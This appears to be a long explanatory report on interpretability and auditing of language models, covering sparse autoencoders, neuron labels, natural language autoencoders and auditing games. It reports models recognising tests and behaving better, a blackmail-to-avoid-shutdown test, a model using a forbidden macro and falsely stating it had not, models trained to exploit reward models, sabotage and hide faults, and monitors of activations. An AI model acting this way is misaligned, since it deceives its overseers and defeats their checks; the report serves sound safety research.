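For example, if the activations are (2, 0.2) and the encoder uses the three directions above as weights with no constants, the scores are 2, −0.83 and −1.17. The two negative scores become 0. The copy is 2 × (1, 0), or (2, 0), so the squared error is 0.04 and the penalty is 2λ. A second feature could remove the remaining error, but training will favour using one only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. The penalty makes the code sparse, meaning that nearly all the scores are 0.

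*Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. The largest dictionary had 33,554,432 features, and on average fewer than 300 were active on any one token. One feature responded most strongly to mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge. Many features worked across languages and also responded to pictures, although the autoencoder was trained only on text. Features also affected what the model did. Anthropic briefly let the public use "Golden Gate Claude", a version with the bridge feature turned up, which kept steering conversations towards the bridge.

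Some of the features were related to deception, power-seeking and flaws in computer code. Templeton and colleagues warn against concluding much from the existence of these features, because a model can represent deception without deceiving anyone. For example, it needs some representation of deception to summarise a spy novel.

### Reading 34 million labels

A person who spent ten seconds on each of 33,554,432 features would need about 93,000 hours, or 47 working years of 2,000 hours each. But many of the features may not be worth reading. Templeton and colleagues call a feature dead if it was never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, and larger dictionaries had a larger share of dead features.

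| Features in the dictionary | Dead | Working years to read all | Working years to read the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 5.8 | 3.8 |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 47 | 16 |

A team of 50 could complete the sixteen working years of work in about four months. But 10 million tokens is a small sample for a model that serves the public, and a feature for something rare could look dead. The dictionary also covers only one layer, and its developers describe it as incomplete. They found that rarer concepts tended to need a larger dictionary before a feature for them appeared. Some rare concepts may therefore be missing from the list altogether, including some that may matter most to an auditor.

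Interactions between features are a much bigger problem than labels. Thirty-four million features form about 5.6 × 10¹⁴ pairs. At ten seconds a pair, one person would need almost 800 million working years to read them, and many behaviours depend on more than two features at a time. An auditor could read only the labels of features active in a particular answer, but at the same speed, 300 labels per token would still take 50 minutes per token, or 250 hours for a 300-token answer.

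### Automated labels and their scores

Other AI models can do most of this reading. In automated labelling, researchers give a language model the texts that most strongly activate a feature or neuron, and it writes a short description. A model given only the description then predicts how strongly the feature or neuron will activate on each token of some other text. The researchers score the description by how closely these predictions match the real activations, regardless of how plausible it sounds to a person.

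Templeton and colleagues used a simpler test for a few features. They asked a stronger model, Claude 3 Opus, to rate how well a feature's description matched the texts that activated it, from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (a clean match). This measures whether the concept is present when the feature is active. An auditor who wants to treat an inactive "deception" feature as evidence that deception is absent needs to know whether deception can occur without activating the feature, which this score does not measure.

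Labels based on the strongest examples can also mislead. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity*, a set of notes, points out that most of the text that activates the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature has nothing to do with the bridge. Labellers may also have several plausible labels to choose from. Templeton and colleagues labelled another feature "transit infrastructure", but "bottlenecks at crossings" might have served just as well, since at least two of the examples they print call a bridge or tunnel a choke point. Only the first label would lead a reader to expect the feature to be active on a text about an empty railway bridge.

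Even perfect labels would describe only the part of the activations that the autoencoder reproduces. Templeton and colleagues' reconstructions accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% unlabelled. To find out how much the missing part matters, researchers can replace the model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how much its performance drops. When OpenAI did this to GPT-4 in 2024, using a dictionary of 16 million features, the model performed about as well as one trained with a tenth of the computing power. This loss is serious for an auditor because the labels would describe a noticeably weaker model than the one awaiting release.

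### Attribution graphs

A list of features does not show how a model gets from one feature to the next. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) traced these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku with attribution graphs, diagrams in which each node is a feature and each arrow is one feature's effect on another.

The researchers first trained a replacement model that uses 30 million features across all its layers in place of the original's neurons. For each prompt, they added error nodes to make up the difference between the two models. Nobody can interpret these nodes, but they show how much of the computation the features miss. The researchers then removed the nodes and arrows that contributed little to the output, and grouped features with similar meanings by hand.

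In one example, the model answered "Austin" when prompted for the capital of the state containing Dallas. It might have memorised the answer or worked it out in two steps. In the graph, features for Dallas led to features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut also ran alongside these two steps.

Because the graph describes the replacement model, Lindsey and colleagues checked it against the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. When they replaced the Texas features with California features, taken from a similar prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model represented the state as an intermediate step.

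In another experiment, the researchers found that the model sometimes planned possible rhymes before it began a line. They had expected it to look for a rhyme only when it reached the end. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before the model began a line that ended in "rabbit", and changing those features changed the ending. The researchers found planned words like these in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned ahead, or the replacement model may have lacked features for the planned words.

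Lindsey and colleagues report that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful graphs capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. Anthropic said at the time that understanding the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words took a few hours of human effort. At three hours a prompt, one person could study about 670 prompts in a working year and, at that success rate, gain satisfying insight into about 170 of them.

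The graphs also cannot show why the model attended to one word and not another, because the replacement model copies the original's attention patterns for each prompt. Some of the tests are weaker than they look, because Lindsey and colleagues hold the earlier layers fixed while they change a feature, which guarantees that some effects will agree with the graph. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's actual output, as in the Sacramento test.

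### DeepMind lowers its aims

In December 2025 the interpretability team at Google DeepMind announced that over the previous year it had turned away from its goal of completely reverse-engineering neural networks. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explain that they were disappointed by progress towards this goal, in their own work and in others'. They had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and found ways to make the reconstructions more accurate. But they couldn't tell how useful a slightly smaller error was, and the error showed no sign of disappearing.

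They learned more by testing the autoencoders on practical tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built from a few interpretable features would work better on unfamiliar data than an ordinary probe, which is a simple classifier trained directly on a model's activations. This was mostly false. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the decision, Nanda said that autoencoders are good for finding hypotheses that researchers would not have thought of, but do worse than "dumb things like steering vectors and linear probes" when researchers already know which concept they want to detect or change.

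A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to or subtract from a model's activations to change its behaviour. Nanda and colleagues' main example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0% because it had become much better at recognising tests. Anthropic researchers computed the difference in activations between a prompt that suggested a test and one that suggested a real user. When they subtracted this vector while the model ran, the rate rose to about 8%. Their very partial understanding of the model was enough to correct the audit. Sparse autoencoders did no better than this one vector.

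DeepMind's team now chooses tasks with a measurable result, such as discovering a hidden goal that other researchers have trained into a model. Nanda and colleagues admit that such tasks can mislead too. A lie detector might score well on a benchmark by catching only models that write "I should lie now", and then miss strategic deception. They see full reverse-engineering as one bet among several, and think anyone who pursues it should judge it by what it lets people do. A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team, which had long pursued a complete account of models' mechanisms, described a similar shift towards present-day safety work.

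### Were neurons readable all along?

Nanda and colleagues list superposition among the obstacles to fully reverse-engineering a model. In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of Goodfire argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread the evidence for superposition. He re-examined a well-known circuit that he and Chris Olah had found in 2019, in which an image model seemed to spread a car feature across unrelated dog neurons. Researchers took this to mean that the model was storing the car feature there for later layers to recover. Cammarata reports that no later layer recovers it, and he knows of no other published circuit of this kind.

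InceptionV1 had almost no interpretable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata made ordinary improvements to its architecture, retrained it at the same size on the same data, and found 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons easy to interpret. Smaller versions had broader neurons, such as one for cars in general, where larger versions had separate neurons for many kinds of car. The smaller versions' neurons did not mix unrelated things together, although superposition would predict that they would.

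For language models, Cammarata gives preliminary estimates from Qwen3-32B, an open model. The estimates are for "poles", which seem to be a neuron's positive and negative responses counted separately. About 90% of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata thinks most neurons that seem to have unrelated jobs started with one job and expanded from it. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and later "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

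The 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable, because the earlier one came from an older model and a different measure of whether a neuron is interpretable. Cammarata says the new percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job. For example, a neuron for the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines, which might be one job or several. Cammarata treats the figures as a rough guide, but they do suggest that neurons in current models are much easier to describe than researchers believed in 2023.

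Other work supports this. Several months earlier, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that neurons describe a model's computation as sparsely as autoencoder features do, and used them to trace circuits without training a second network. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion to Cammarata's essay, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) set the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in another Qwen model to zero each time it ran, which raised its average prediction error by only 2.9%. But average error on ordinary text could stay almost the same even if the model lost some rare behaviour, and audits are often about rare behaviours.

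Tigges and colleagues also had AI agents experiment on neurons and describe them. They tested the descriptions in three ways:

- A judge model used a description to tell passages that activated the neuron from random text, and was right 95% of the time.
- A model predicted the neuron's strong activations token by token. When the researchers put these predictions in place of the real activations, they repaired 73% of the damage from switching the neuron off, as a share of the most that could be repaired.
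- A model used the description to write text that activated the neuron more strongly than anything in 10 billion tokens of ordinary text.

The third result is the most impressive, because the model had to go beyond the examples it had seen. The first is less useful for monitoring than it sounds. If a neuron responds strongly to one passage in a thousand, and the judge has false positive and false negative rates of 5%, the judge will flag about 50 passages wrongly for every one it flags correctly.

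In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap (2026), working through Anthropic's fellowship programme, suggest that neurons had seemed confusing because researchers focused on what activates them. They also looked at what neurons add to a model's output. One neuron in a Llama model responds to questions about password-cracking software and about the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it makes the model more likely to write "John" (the software is called John the Ripper). An automated description based on the inputs did not mention the name. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

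### Neurons in safety work

In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) gave neurons the kind of practical test that DeepMind's team favours. They chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, then used them for several tasks without further training. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using neurons to change a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained steering methods.

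Auditors might gain more from comparing each neuron in a fine-tuned model with the same neuron in the original. Shone and Dunlap did this with model organisms, models that researchers have deliberately given a known fault, such as a backdoor. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviour. An auditor with limited time can concentrate on the neurons that changed and doesn't need to understand the rest of the model. The method requires a trustworthy earlier version of the model, and it could not reveal a fault that both versions share.

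They also examined models that had supposedly unlearned hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge through mechanisms that resemble backdoors instead of removing it. An auditor with only black-box access might see these models fail a test of hazardous knowledge and conclude that the knowledge was gone.

### From labelled parts to complex behaviour

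Even if Cammarata is right about neurons, labelling them all would not explain how a model behaves over a long task. Suppose an AI agent switches off a log while repairing a server, and the labels of its active neurons include "permission", "log file" and "disable". The same neurons could be active whether the agent misread its instructions or wanted to hide its work. To tell which, an auditor would need to know how the neurons affected one another, probably over thousands of tokens and several uses of outside tools. Nanda and colleagues found that most existing interpretability methods work poorly on this kind of behaviour.

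Perfect labels would not remove the difficulty, even in a tiny network. Each of the six components in Hadad and colleagues' network has an exact label, but the components still allow two incompatible explanations of the output.

The number of neurons is also a problem. Going by its published dimensions, Qwen3-32B has about 1.6 million neurons, so a person could read one label for each in a little over two working years. But if the 7.8% of activations that Tigges and colleagues kept is typical, roughly 128,000 neurons matter for each token, and reading their labels for a single token would take about 355 hours. AI agents could read the labels and report back, but the auditor would then rely on their summary and need some way to test it.

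Researchers could test the labels by comparing how well auditors predict a model's answers with and without them. testingthewaters (2026), a commentator on Goodfire's work, argues in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that an explanation should be more informative about a model's behaviour than reading the prompt, and should also work on unusual inputs, such as jailbreaks, gibberish and patterns the model has to learn on the spot. The published scores for neuron descriptions mostly measure how well they predict the neuron's activity, which is much easier than predicting the model's behaviour.

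Until labels pass a test like that, they are better for finding faults than for ruling them out. An auditor who finds a suspicious neuron can switch it off and see whether the behaviour changes, much as Lindsey and colleagues did with Texas, and can trust the result without understanding the whole model. It is harder to show that a model has no faults. If 2 to 4% of the neurons in Qwen3-32B are not understood, a fault could lie in any of those 33,000 to 66,000 neurons. It could also lie in a combination of neurons whose labels all look harmless.

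## Translating a model's internal states into sentences

Researchers can train another AI model to describe a whole list of activations in ordinary sentences, instead of labelling a model's parts one by one. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues at Anthropic introduced a way of doing this in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (May 2026). Like a sparse autoencoder, a natural language autoencoder compresses activations and then rebuilds them, but the compressed form is a short text instead of a set of feature scores.

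### From an activation to a text and back

The method uses three copies of the same model:

1. The original model stays unchanged. Researchers give it text to read and record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through.
2. The verbaliser receives a prompt that asks it to describe an activation. At one position in the prompt, researchers insert the recorded activation where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbaliser then writes a description.
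3. The reconstructor reads only this description and produces its own version of the activation.
4. Training adjusts the verbaliser and the reconstructor to bring the rebuilt activation closer to the original.

Training reduces the loss, which is the average of ‖h − ĥ‖², where h is the original activation, scaled to length 1, and ĥ is the rebuilt one. For example, if h is (0.6, 0.8) and ĥ is (0.8, 0.6), the squared error is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report results as the fraction of variance explained, 1 − L/V, where L is the loss and V is the average squared error from always guessing the mean activation. This fraction is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for guessing the mean. With a loss of 0.08 and a V of 0.2, it is 0.6.

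The reconstructor can learn by ordinary training because the right answer is known. Nobody knows the right description of an activation, so the verbaliser learns by trial and error. Training makes it more likely to write the kinds of descriptions that lead to small reconstruction errors.

Nothing in the loss requires the text to be readable, so the two copies could develop a code that people can't understand. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text even while the reconstructions improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore train both copies on readable summaries first. They cut passages off at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 what a language model would be "thinking about" at each cut. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. After this preparation, the reconstructions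 explain 0.3 to 0.4 of the variance. Further training, with a penalty that discourages the verbaliser from drifting away from readable text, raises the figure to 0.6 to 0.8.

The researchers checked for a hidden code by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their points and translating them into French. The reconstructions became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

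Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt used in this preparation "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases, because the verbaliser starts from one model's guesses about what another would be thinking. When a description reads like a train of thought, that may be partly due to Opus 4.5's summaries.

### How much a short text can carry

A description is at most about 500 tokens long, or about 375 words. At 10 bits per word, a description of that length carries about 3,750 bits. An activation with 5,000 numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 80,000 bits, more than twenty times as much.

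An approximate copy needs far less information. If the 5,000 numbers were independent and followed bell curves of equal width, explaining 70% of their variance would take about 4,300 bits, close to what the text can carry. Explaining 99% would take about 16,600 bits. A string of 500 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can hold only about 7,800 bits, even if it doesn't have to be readable. Real activations are correlated, which lowers these requirements, and the reconstructor's weights already encode a lot about what activations usually look like. But precision still requires a lot of information, since each halving of the unexplained variance takes another 2,500 bits in this example.

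The descriptions therefore leave 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained, about as much as the sparse autoencoders for Claude 3 Sonnet did. The unexplained part could matter, because variance measures how much the numbers change, not how much they affect behaviour.

Some of the text may also give the auditor no new information. A verbaliser could help the reconstructor by copying what the model had just read, and the descriptions do sometimes quote it. The descriptions can't reproduce everything the model read, because training uses passages longer than 500 tokens. In five tests, the researchers knew what an activation should contain, such as a user's occupation. The descriptions became more informative during training, though in one test accuracy rose only from 83% to 86%. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a language model with the original text would probably do well on all five tests.

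### Changing the model by editing the text

Better evidence comes from editing a description and checking whether the model's output changes to match. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the couplet about a carrot that Lindsey and colleagues had used to study planned rhymes. The description of the model's activation at the end of the first line already included "rabbit". The researchers replaced "rabbit" with "mouse", "habit" with "house" and "carrot" with "cheese". They rebuilt an activation from each version of the description and added the difference between the two to the model's activations. The model then switched to the new rhymes about half the time, sometimes with odd results.

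The edit might simply have made the word "mouse" more likely. A second experiment avoids that problem. A user asked for a random odd number, but the model's instructions contained a formula that rewarded even numbers. The model nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. When the researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and applied the difference in the same way, odd answers became much more common. A random change of the same kind had less effect. However, the behaviour is fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

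### Why Claude answered in Russian

Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes replied in Russian, Arabic or another language to prompts written entirely in English. Anthropic's researchers used the descriptions to investigate this before releasing the model.

In one conversation, the user mentioned vodka and the model answered in Russian. The descriptions of the model's internal states referred to Russian before the word "vodka" appeared, which suggested that the word had not prompted the switch. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. They then counted mentions of languages in the descriptions for five conversations, each with a switch to a different language. In all five, the descriptions mentioned the language of the reply long before it began, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages.

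The descriptions suggested that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker. A model might learn to look for a user's hidden native language if its training data rewarded it for doing so. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues suspected that someone had translated prompts into English but left the replies in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

The descriptions gave the researchers a hypothesis they could test by other means. An outside auditor without access to the training data could not have tested it. Even the faulty examples in that data are not conclusive, because the model might still switch languages without them, and retraining it without them would show whether it does.

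Another case shows how easily an auditor could misread a single description. Opus 4.6 used a calculation tool that the researchers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions referred to deception, but only at the point where the model wrote its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive anyone. An attribution graph supported this account by showing that the model had worked out its own answer before calling the tool and relied more on that answer than on the tool's.

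### Unspoken awareness of being tested

Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed that a model may behave better when it recognises a test. Auditors can look for signs of this in what the model writes, but it may recognise a test without mentioning it. In a simulated scenario where Opus 4.6 could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down, it declined and expressed no suspicion. But one description of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

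To measure this more widely, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of the model's responses, generated a description at each one, and had a grading model look for references to being tested. They counted a response as showing awareness if any of its 50 descriptions contained such a reference. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grading model on 97% of them.

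They applied this method to 16 evaluations, seven of alignment and nine of capabilities. The measured rate of awareness was above 5% on ten of them, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned a test in its output. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, gives rates of 16% for a test of destructive actions while coding and 26% for SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark. The rate was below 1% for ordinary conversations on Claude's website. The method flagged two of 50 coding sessions by Anthropic staff, and both were about designing evaluations.

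Fraser-Taliente and colleagues treat those two sessions, or 4%, as an approximate noise floor. With a sample of 50, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%, so an evaluation just above 5% does not clearly stand out from ordinary coding, though the 16% and 26% rates are harder to dismiss. The method also magnifies small errors because it flags a response if any one of 50 descriptions refers to a test. If the verbaliser wrongly referred to a test once in every thousand descriptions, and these mistakes were independent, the method would flag almost 5% of responses.

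Two further experiments tested whether the measure rises and falls when it should. In the first, pushing the model's activations towards a pattern associated with being tested raised the measured awareness on all six evaluations, and pushing them the other way lowered it. This mainly shows that the verbaliser can detect the pattern when it is present. In the second, the researchers rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic, for example by turning an exam question about a chemical compound into a message from someone who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

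These results make it likely that Opus 4.6 recognised some tests without writing that it had, but they don't show how often. On the blackmail test, the measure detected less awareness than the model openly expressed, apparently because 50 tokens were too small a sample of a response thousands of tokens long. A model may also recognise a test without changing its behaviour. One description for SWE-bench Verified contained the phrase "Consistent with swebench task format", which gives no reason to think the model would have written different code for a real customer.

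A simpler method would be to ask the model afterwards whether it had been in a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues object that the question might lead it to work out something it had not noticed at the time, and that a deceptive model might lie.

### False details and true themes

The verbaliser also confabulates, making false statements about the model's internal state or what the model has read. In the rhyming experiment, a description quoted the words "Wearing my white jacket", which were not in the prompt. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, extract checkable claims from descriptions and compare them with the original text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and that share stayed roughly the same throughout training.

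General claims were more reliable than specific ones. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbaliser correctly identified the subject but named a particular chronicle that the passage did not mention. Most false claims, like this one, were related to the text in some way.

Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, suggest why training might leave such errors in place. The reconstructor needs enough information to identify the activation, and a false sentence can supply it. The philosopher Keith Donnellan made a similar point about language in 1966. Someone at a party can ask about "the man drinking a martini" and be understood, even if the man's glass contains water. Similarly, naming the wrong Korean chronicle still directs the reconstructor towards Korean history. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* raises the related problem that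 users judge a description by a single reconstruction score when they need to know whether each claim in it is true.

Researchers can try to score individual claims by deleting each one and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more on average than deleting false ones, but the results varied too much to settle whether a particular claim was true. True claims were also more likely to recur in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens, so they give repeated claims more weight. But the verbaliser might make the same mistake about several similar activations, so repetition is not independent confirmation.

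A different reward might reduce the problem. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, point out that two descriptions can earn the same score even when one is more informative. Suppose one description fits only the values −1 and 1, equally often, and another fits a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. For both, the best single guess is 0, with an average squared error of 1, but only the first description rules out values near 0. Their method models the whole range of activations that fit a description and uses it to set the verbaliser's reward. On three families of open models, it limited the growth of confabulation. The growth in those models suggests that the flat rate in Anthropic's models may not hold everywhere.

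All these checks test claims about the text, which anyone can compare with the original. Auditors are more interested in what the model was planning or suspected, and they can't check those claims the same way. The verbaliser is a full language model, so it might infer a plausible plan from an activation that contains only the subject of a conversation. A linear probe only multiplies and adds, so it is much less able to make such inferences. Anthropic's researchers therefore look for recurring themes in the verbaliser's output and try to confirm them by other methods.

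### States that may have no words

A verbaliser can also leave things out because it cannot express them. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give the example of a model with a planted backdoor that may be unable to put the trigger into words, even though other methods can detect it in the activations. They are unsure whether a natural language autoencoder would find the trigger.

Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) report in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* that language models have a set of representations that they can put into words and use flexibly in reasoning, alongside a much larger amount of automatic processing. They compare this with the way people can report a plan to repair an engine but not how their eyes pick out the edges of a face. A verbaliser starts as a copy of the model, so it may be better at describing these representations than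 the automatic processing. Training does reward it for conveying anything that helps to rebuild the activation, but it may have no phrase for a concept that people lack. The new words that Hewitt and colleagues trained might help with such concepts.

Each description also covers only one activation at one layer. An auditor can learn from it that the model represents Texas, but not how the model got from Dallas to Texas. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not reveal the algorithms a model uses or how its representations combine across layers.

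### The cost of reading everything

The main stage of training an autoencoder for Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on 16 high-end chips. Auditors may not have to repeat this training for every version of a model. Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) found in *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* that they could reuse an autoencoder on lightly fine-tuned versions without retraining it. Reconstruction quality dropped noticeably only for the largest model they tried, so reuse may work less well on much larger models.

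Using the autoencoder also takes a lot of compute, because the verbaliser writes hundreds of tokens for every token it examines. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to cover every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens. At 500 tokens each, the descriptions for a 10,000-token transcript would total 5 million tokens, or about 3.75 million words. A person reading 238 words a minute would need six and a half 40-hour weeks to read them. An AI agent working on a long task can easily produce more than 10,000 tokens, so auditors have to choose which parts to examine. They can have other AI models search and summarise the descriptions.

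### Asking a question about an activation

An auditor who already has a question might prefer an activation oracle, Karvonen and colleagues' name for a model that receives an activation and answers questions about it, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train these oracles on activations from conversations, using questions whose answers they already know. In one example, the user had asked the assistant to construct a logical paradox involving quantum mechanics. The oracle received an activation from that conversation and had to answer how the assistant engaged the user.

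Researchers can train oracles this way only on questions they know how to answer in at least some cases. They must then hope that the skill carries over to other questions, such as those about hidden goals. A natural language autoencoder can train on any activation, because it learns by trying to reconstruct the activation itself.

An auditor's question can also suggest its answer. If asked whether the model thinks the user is Russian, an oracle could guess "yes" without finding anything about Russian in the activation. A verbaliser that mentions Russian without being asked provides better evidence. The researchers also had no particular reason to ask about a user's native language before they read the descriptions of Opus 4.6.

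Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found that rewording a question could raise or lower their accuracy by 10 percentage points. When asked about a response on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave a confident but made-up explanation about memorable brand names. The researchers used a small, simple set of training questions, so better oracles may be less erratic. Oracles that started from a trained verbaliser did better than those that started from the unmodified model. But first training the oracle to reproduce the last few words before an activation, which takes less compute, often worked about as well as starting from a verbaliser.

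### Anthropic's change of priorities

In December 2026 Lindsey explained why Anthropic's interpretability team had moved away from seeking a complete account of models' mechanisms. The team now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, though it continues some basic work on how models think and generalise.

One reason to translate a model's internal states into sentences is that developers may soon learn less from what models write. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. AI systems, including Claude, have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what the models were "thinking" or what in their situation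 led them to do it.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already used natural language autoencoders for such questions in pre-release audits of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, Mythos Preview used a macro after being told not to, then added a line to its code stating that it had used none. The autoencoders' descriptions suggested that it was trying to mislead whoever graded the task, although it had not written that it was. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. The team does not yet think these monitors are reliable enough to be the main safeguard, but they can help catch problems that monitors of a model's writing may miss.

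## Audits by people and AI agents, and how they are tested

Researchers can measure how often an auditing method misses a fault only if they already know what the fault is. They therefore hold auditing games, in which one team trains a hidden fault into a model and other people try to find it without knowing what it is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues proposed these games in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025) to check whether an audit would uncover a serious problem.

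### A model that exploits its graders

Many developers train a language model using a reward model, a second model that scores answers. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Reward models have biases, and Marks and colleagues gave their language model the hidden objective of exploiting those biases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, who later audited a version based on Claude 3.5 Haiku, describe two stages of training. The first used invented documents about a supposed University of Oxford study, which listed 52 preferences that all reward models were said to share. These ranged from liking chocolate in recipes to disliking advice to see a doctor. The second stage taught the model to act on 47 of these preferences and to hide that it was doing so.

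An auditor who notices the chocolate has found one quirk but cannot predict from it that the model will also avoid recommending doctors. Both behaviors have the same root cause, which is that the model does whatever it believes a reward model will score highly.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams of people who played the original game found the hidden objective. According to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, earlier successes at this game depended on access to the training data, which outside auditors rarely have. Four teams are also too few to measure a success rate. If every team had the same chance of success, three successes out of four would be consistent with any chance from about 19% to 99%. The same people also can't replay the game to test a new tool, because they now know the answer.

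A later game was closer to an ordinary audit because some of the models had no planted fault. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's audit procedure on five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage the company. A person working with an AI auditing agent identified all three and flagged neither of the others. Tossing a coin for each model would get all five right one time in 32. However, the researchers had not trained the saboteurs to hide their sabotage, so the result applies only to a model that sabotages openly.

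### Replacing the players with AI agents

An auditing agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out an audit and reports its findings. Researchers can run the same agent repeatedly, starting fresh each time, and compare its results with and without a particular tool. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes three such agents built at Anthropic.

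The first agent investigates a model freely, using conversation, data analysis and interpretability tools. In one run, it guessed from the model's internal features that the model recommended bottled water too often, then confirmed this by questioning it. On the Marks game, the agent succeeded in 13% of single runs. It tended to settle on an early hypothesis and stop looking for others. When Bricken and colleagues ran many copies in parallel and had another agent pool their findings, the success rate rose to 42%.

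Four independent runs would achieve about that, and ten would reach 75%, if someone could always pick out the right answer. Pooling runs helps only when they fail for different reasons, so it can't catch something that every run overlooks.

The second agent builds tests for a behaviour that a researcher names, and 88% of its tests could distinguish models with the behaviour from models without it. The third agent holds hundreds of conversations with a model to look for anything worrying. It found seven of ten planted behaviours, but a person then had to review the many suspicious transcripts it produced.

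Bricken and colleagues developed their investigator on the same game they used to test it, so its success rates may be too high. They also found that agents fail in ways people don't, such as losing track of a long investigation. A tool that helps an agent may therefore not help a person, and vice versa.

### Fifty-six models with hidden behaviours

AuditBench tests agents on many faults instead of one. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each to play a fictional assistant with one of 14 hidden behaviours. One behaviour is to give Anthropic researchers only positive feedback while treating everyone else normally. Another is to subtly favour Russia's interests in policy discussions.

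The researchers made four models for each behaviour by combining two ways of planting it with two ways of teaching the model to hide it. To plant a behaviour, they trained the model either on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated it, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, or on 40,000 documents describing fictional tests in which the assistant had shown it. They then got the models to confess and had another AI model rewrite the confessions to reveal nothing. They trained all the models on the rewritten replies and on conversations that showed the behaviour, and for half of them they also penalised the original confessions.

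The auditor was Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most runs, use one additional tool. At the end of each run it submitted ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if any of them matched. It audited every model 16 times in each of 13 set-ups, for a total of about 11,600 audits.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Successful runs |
|---|---|
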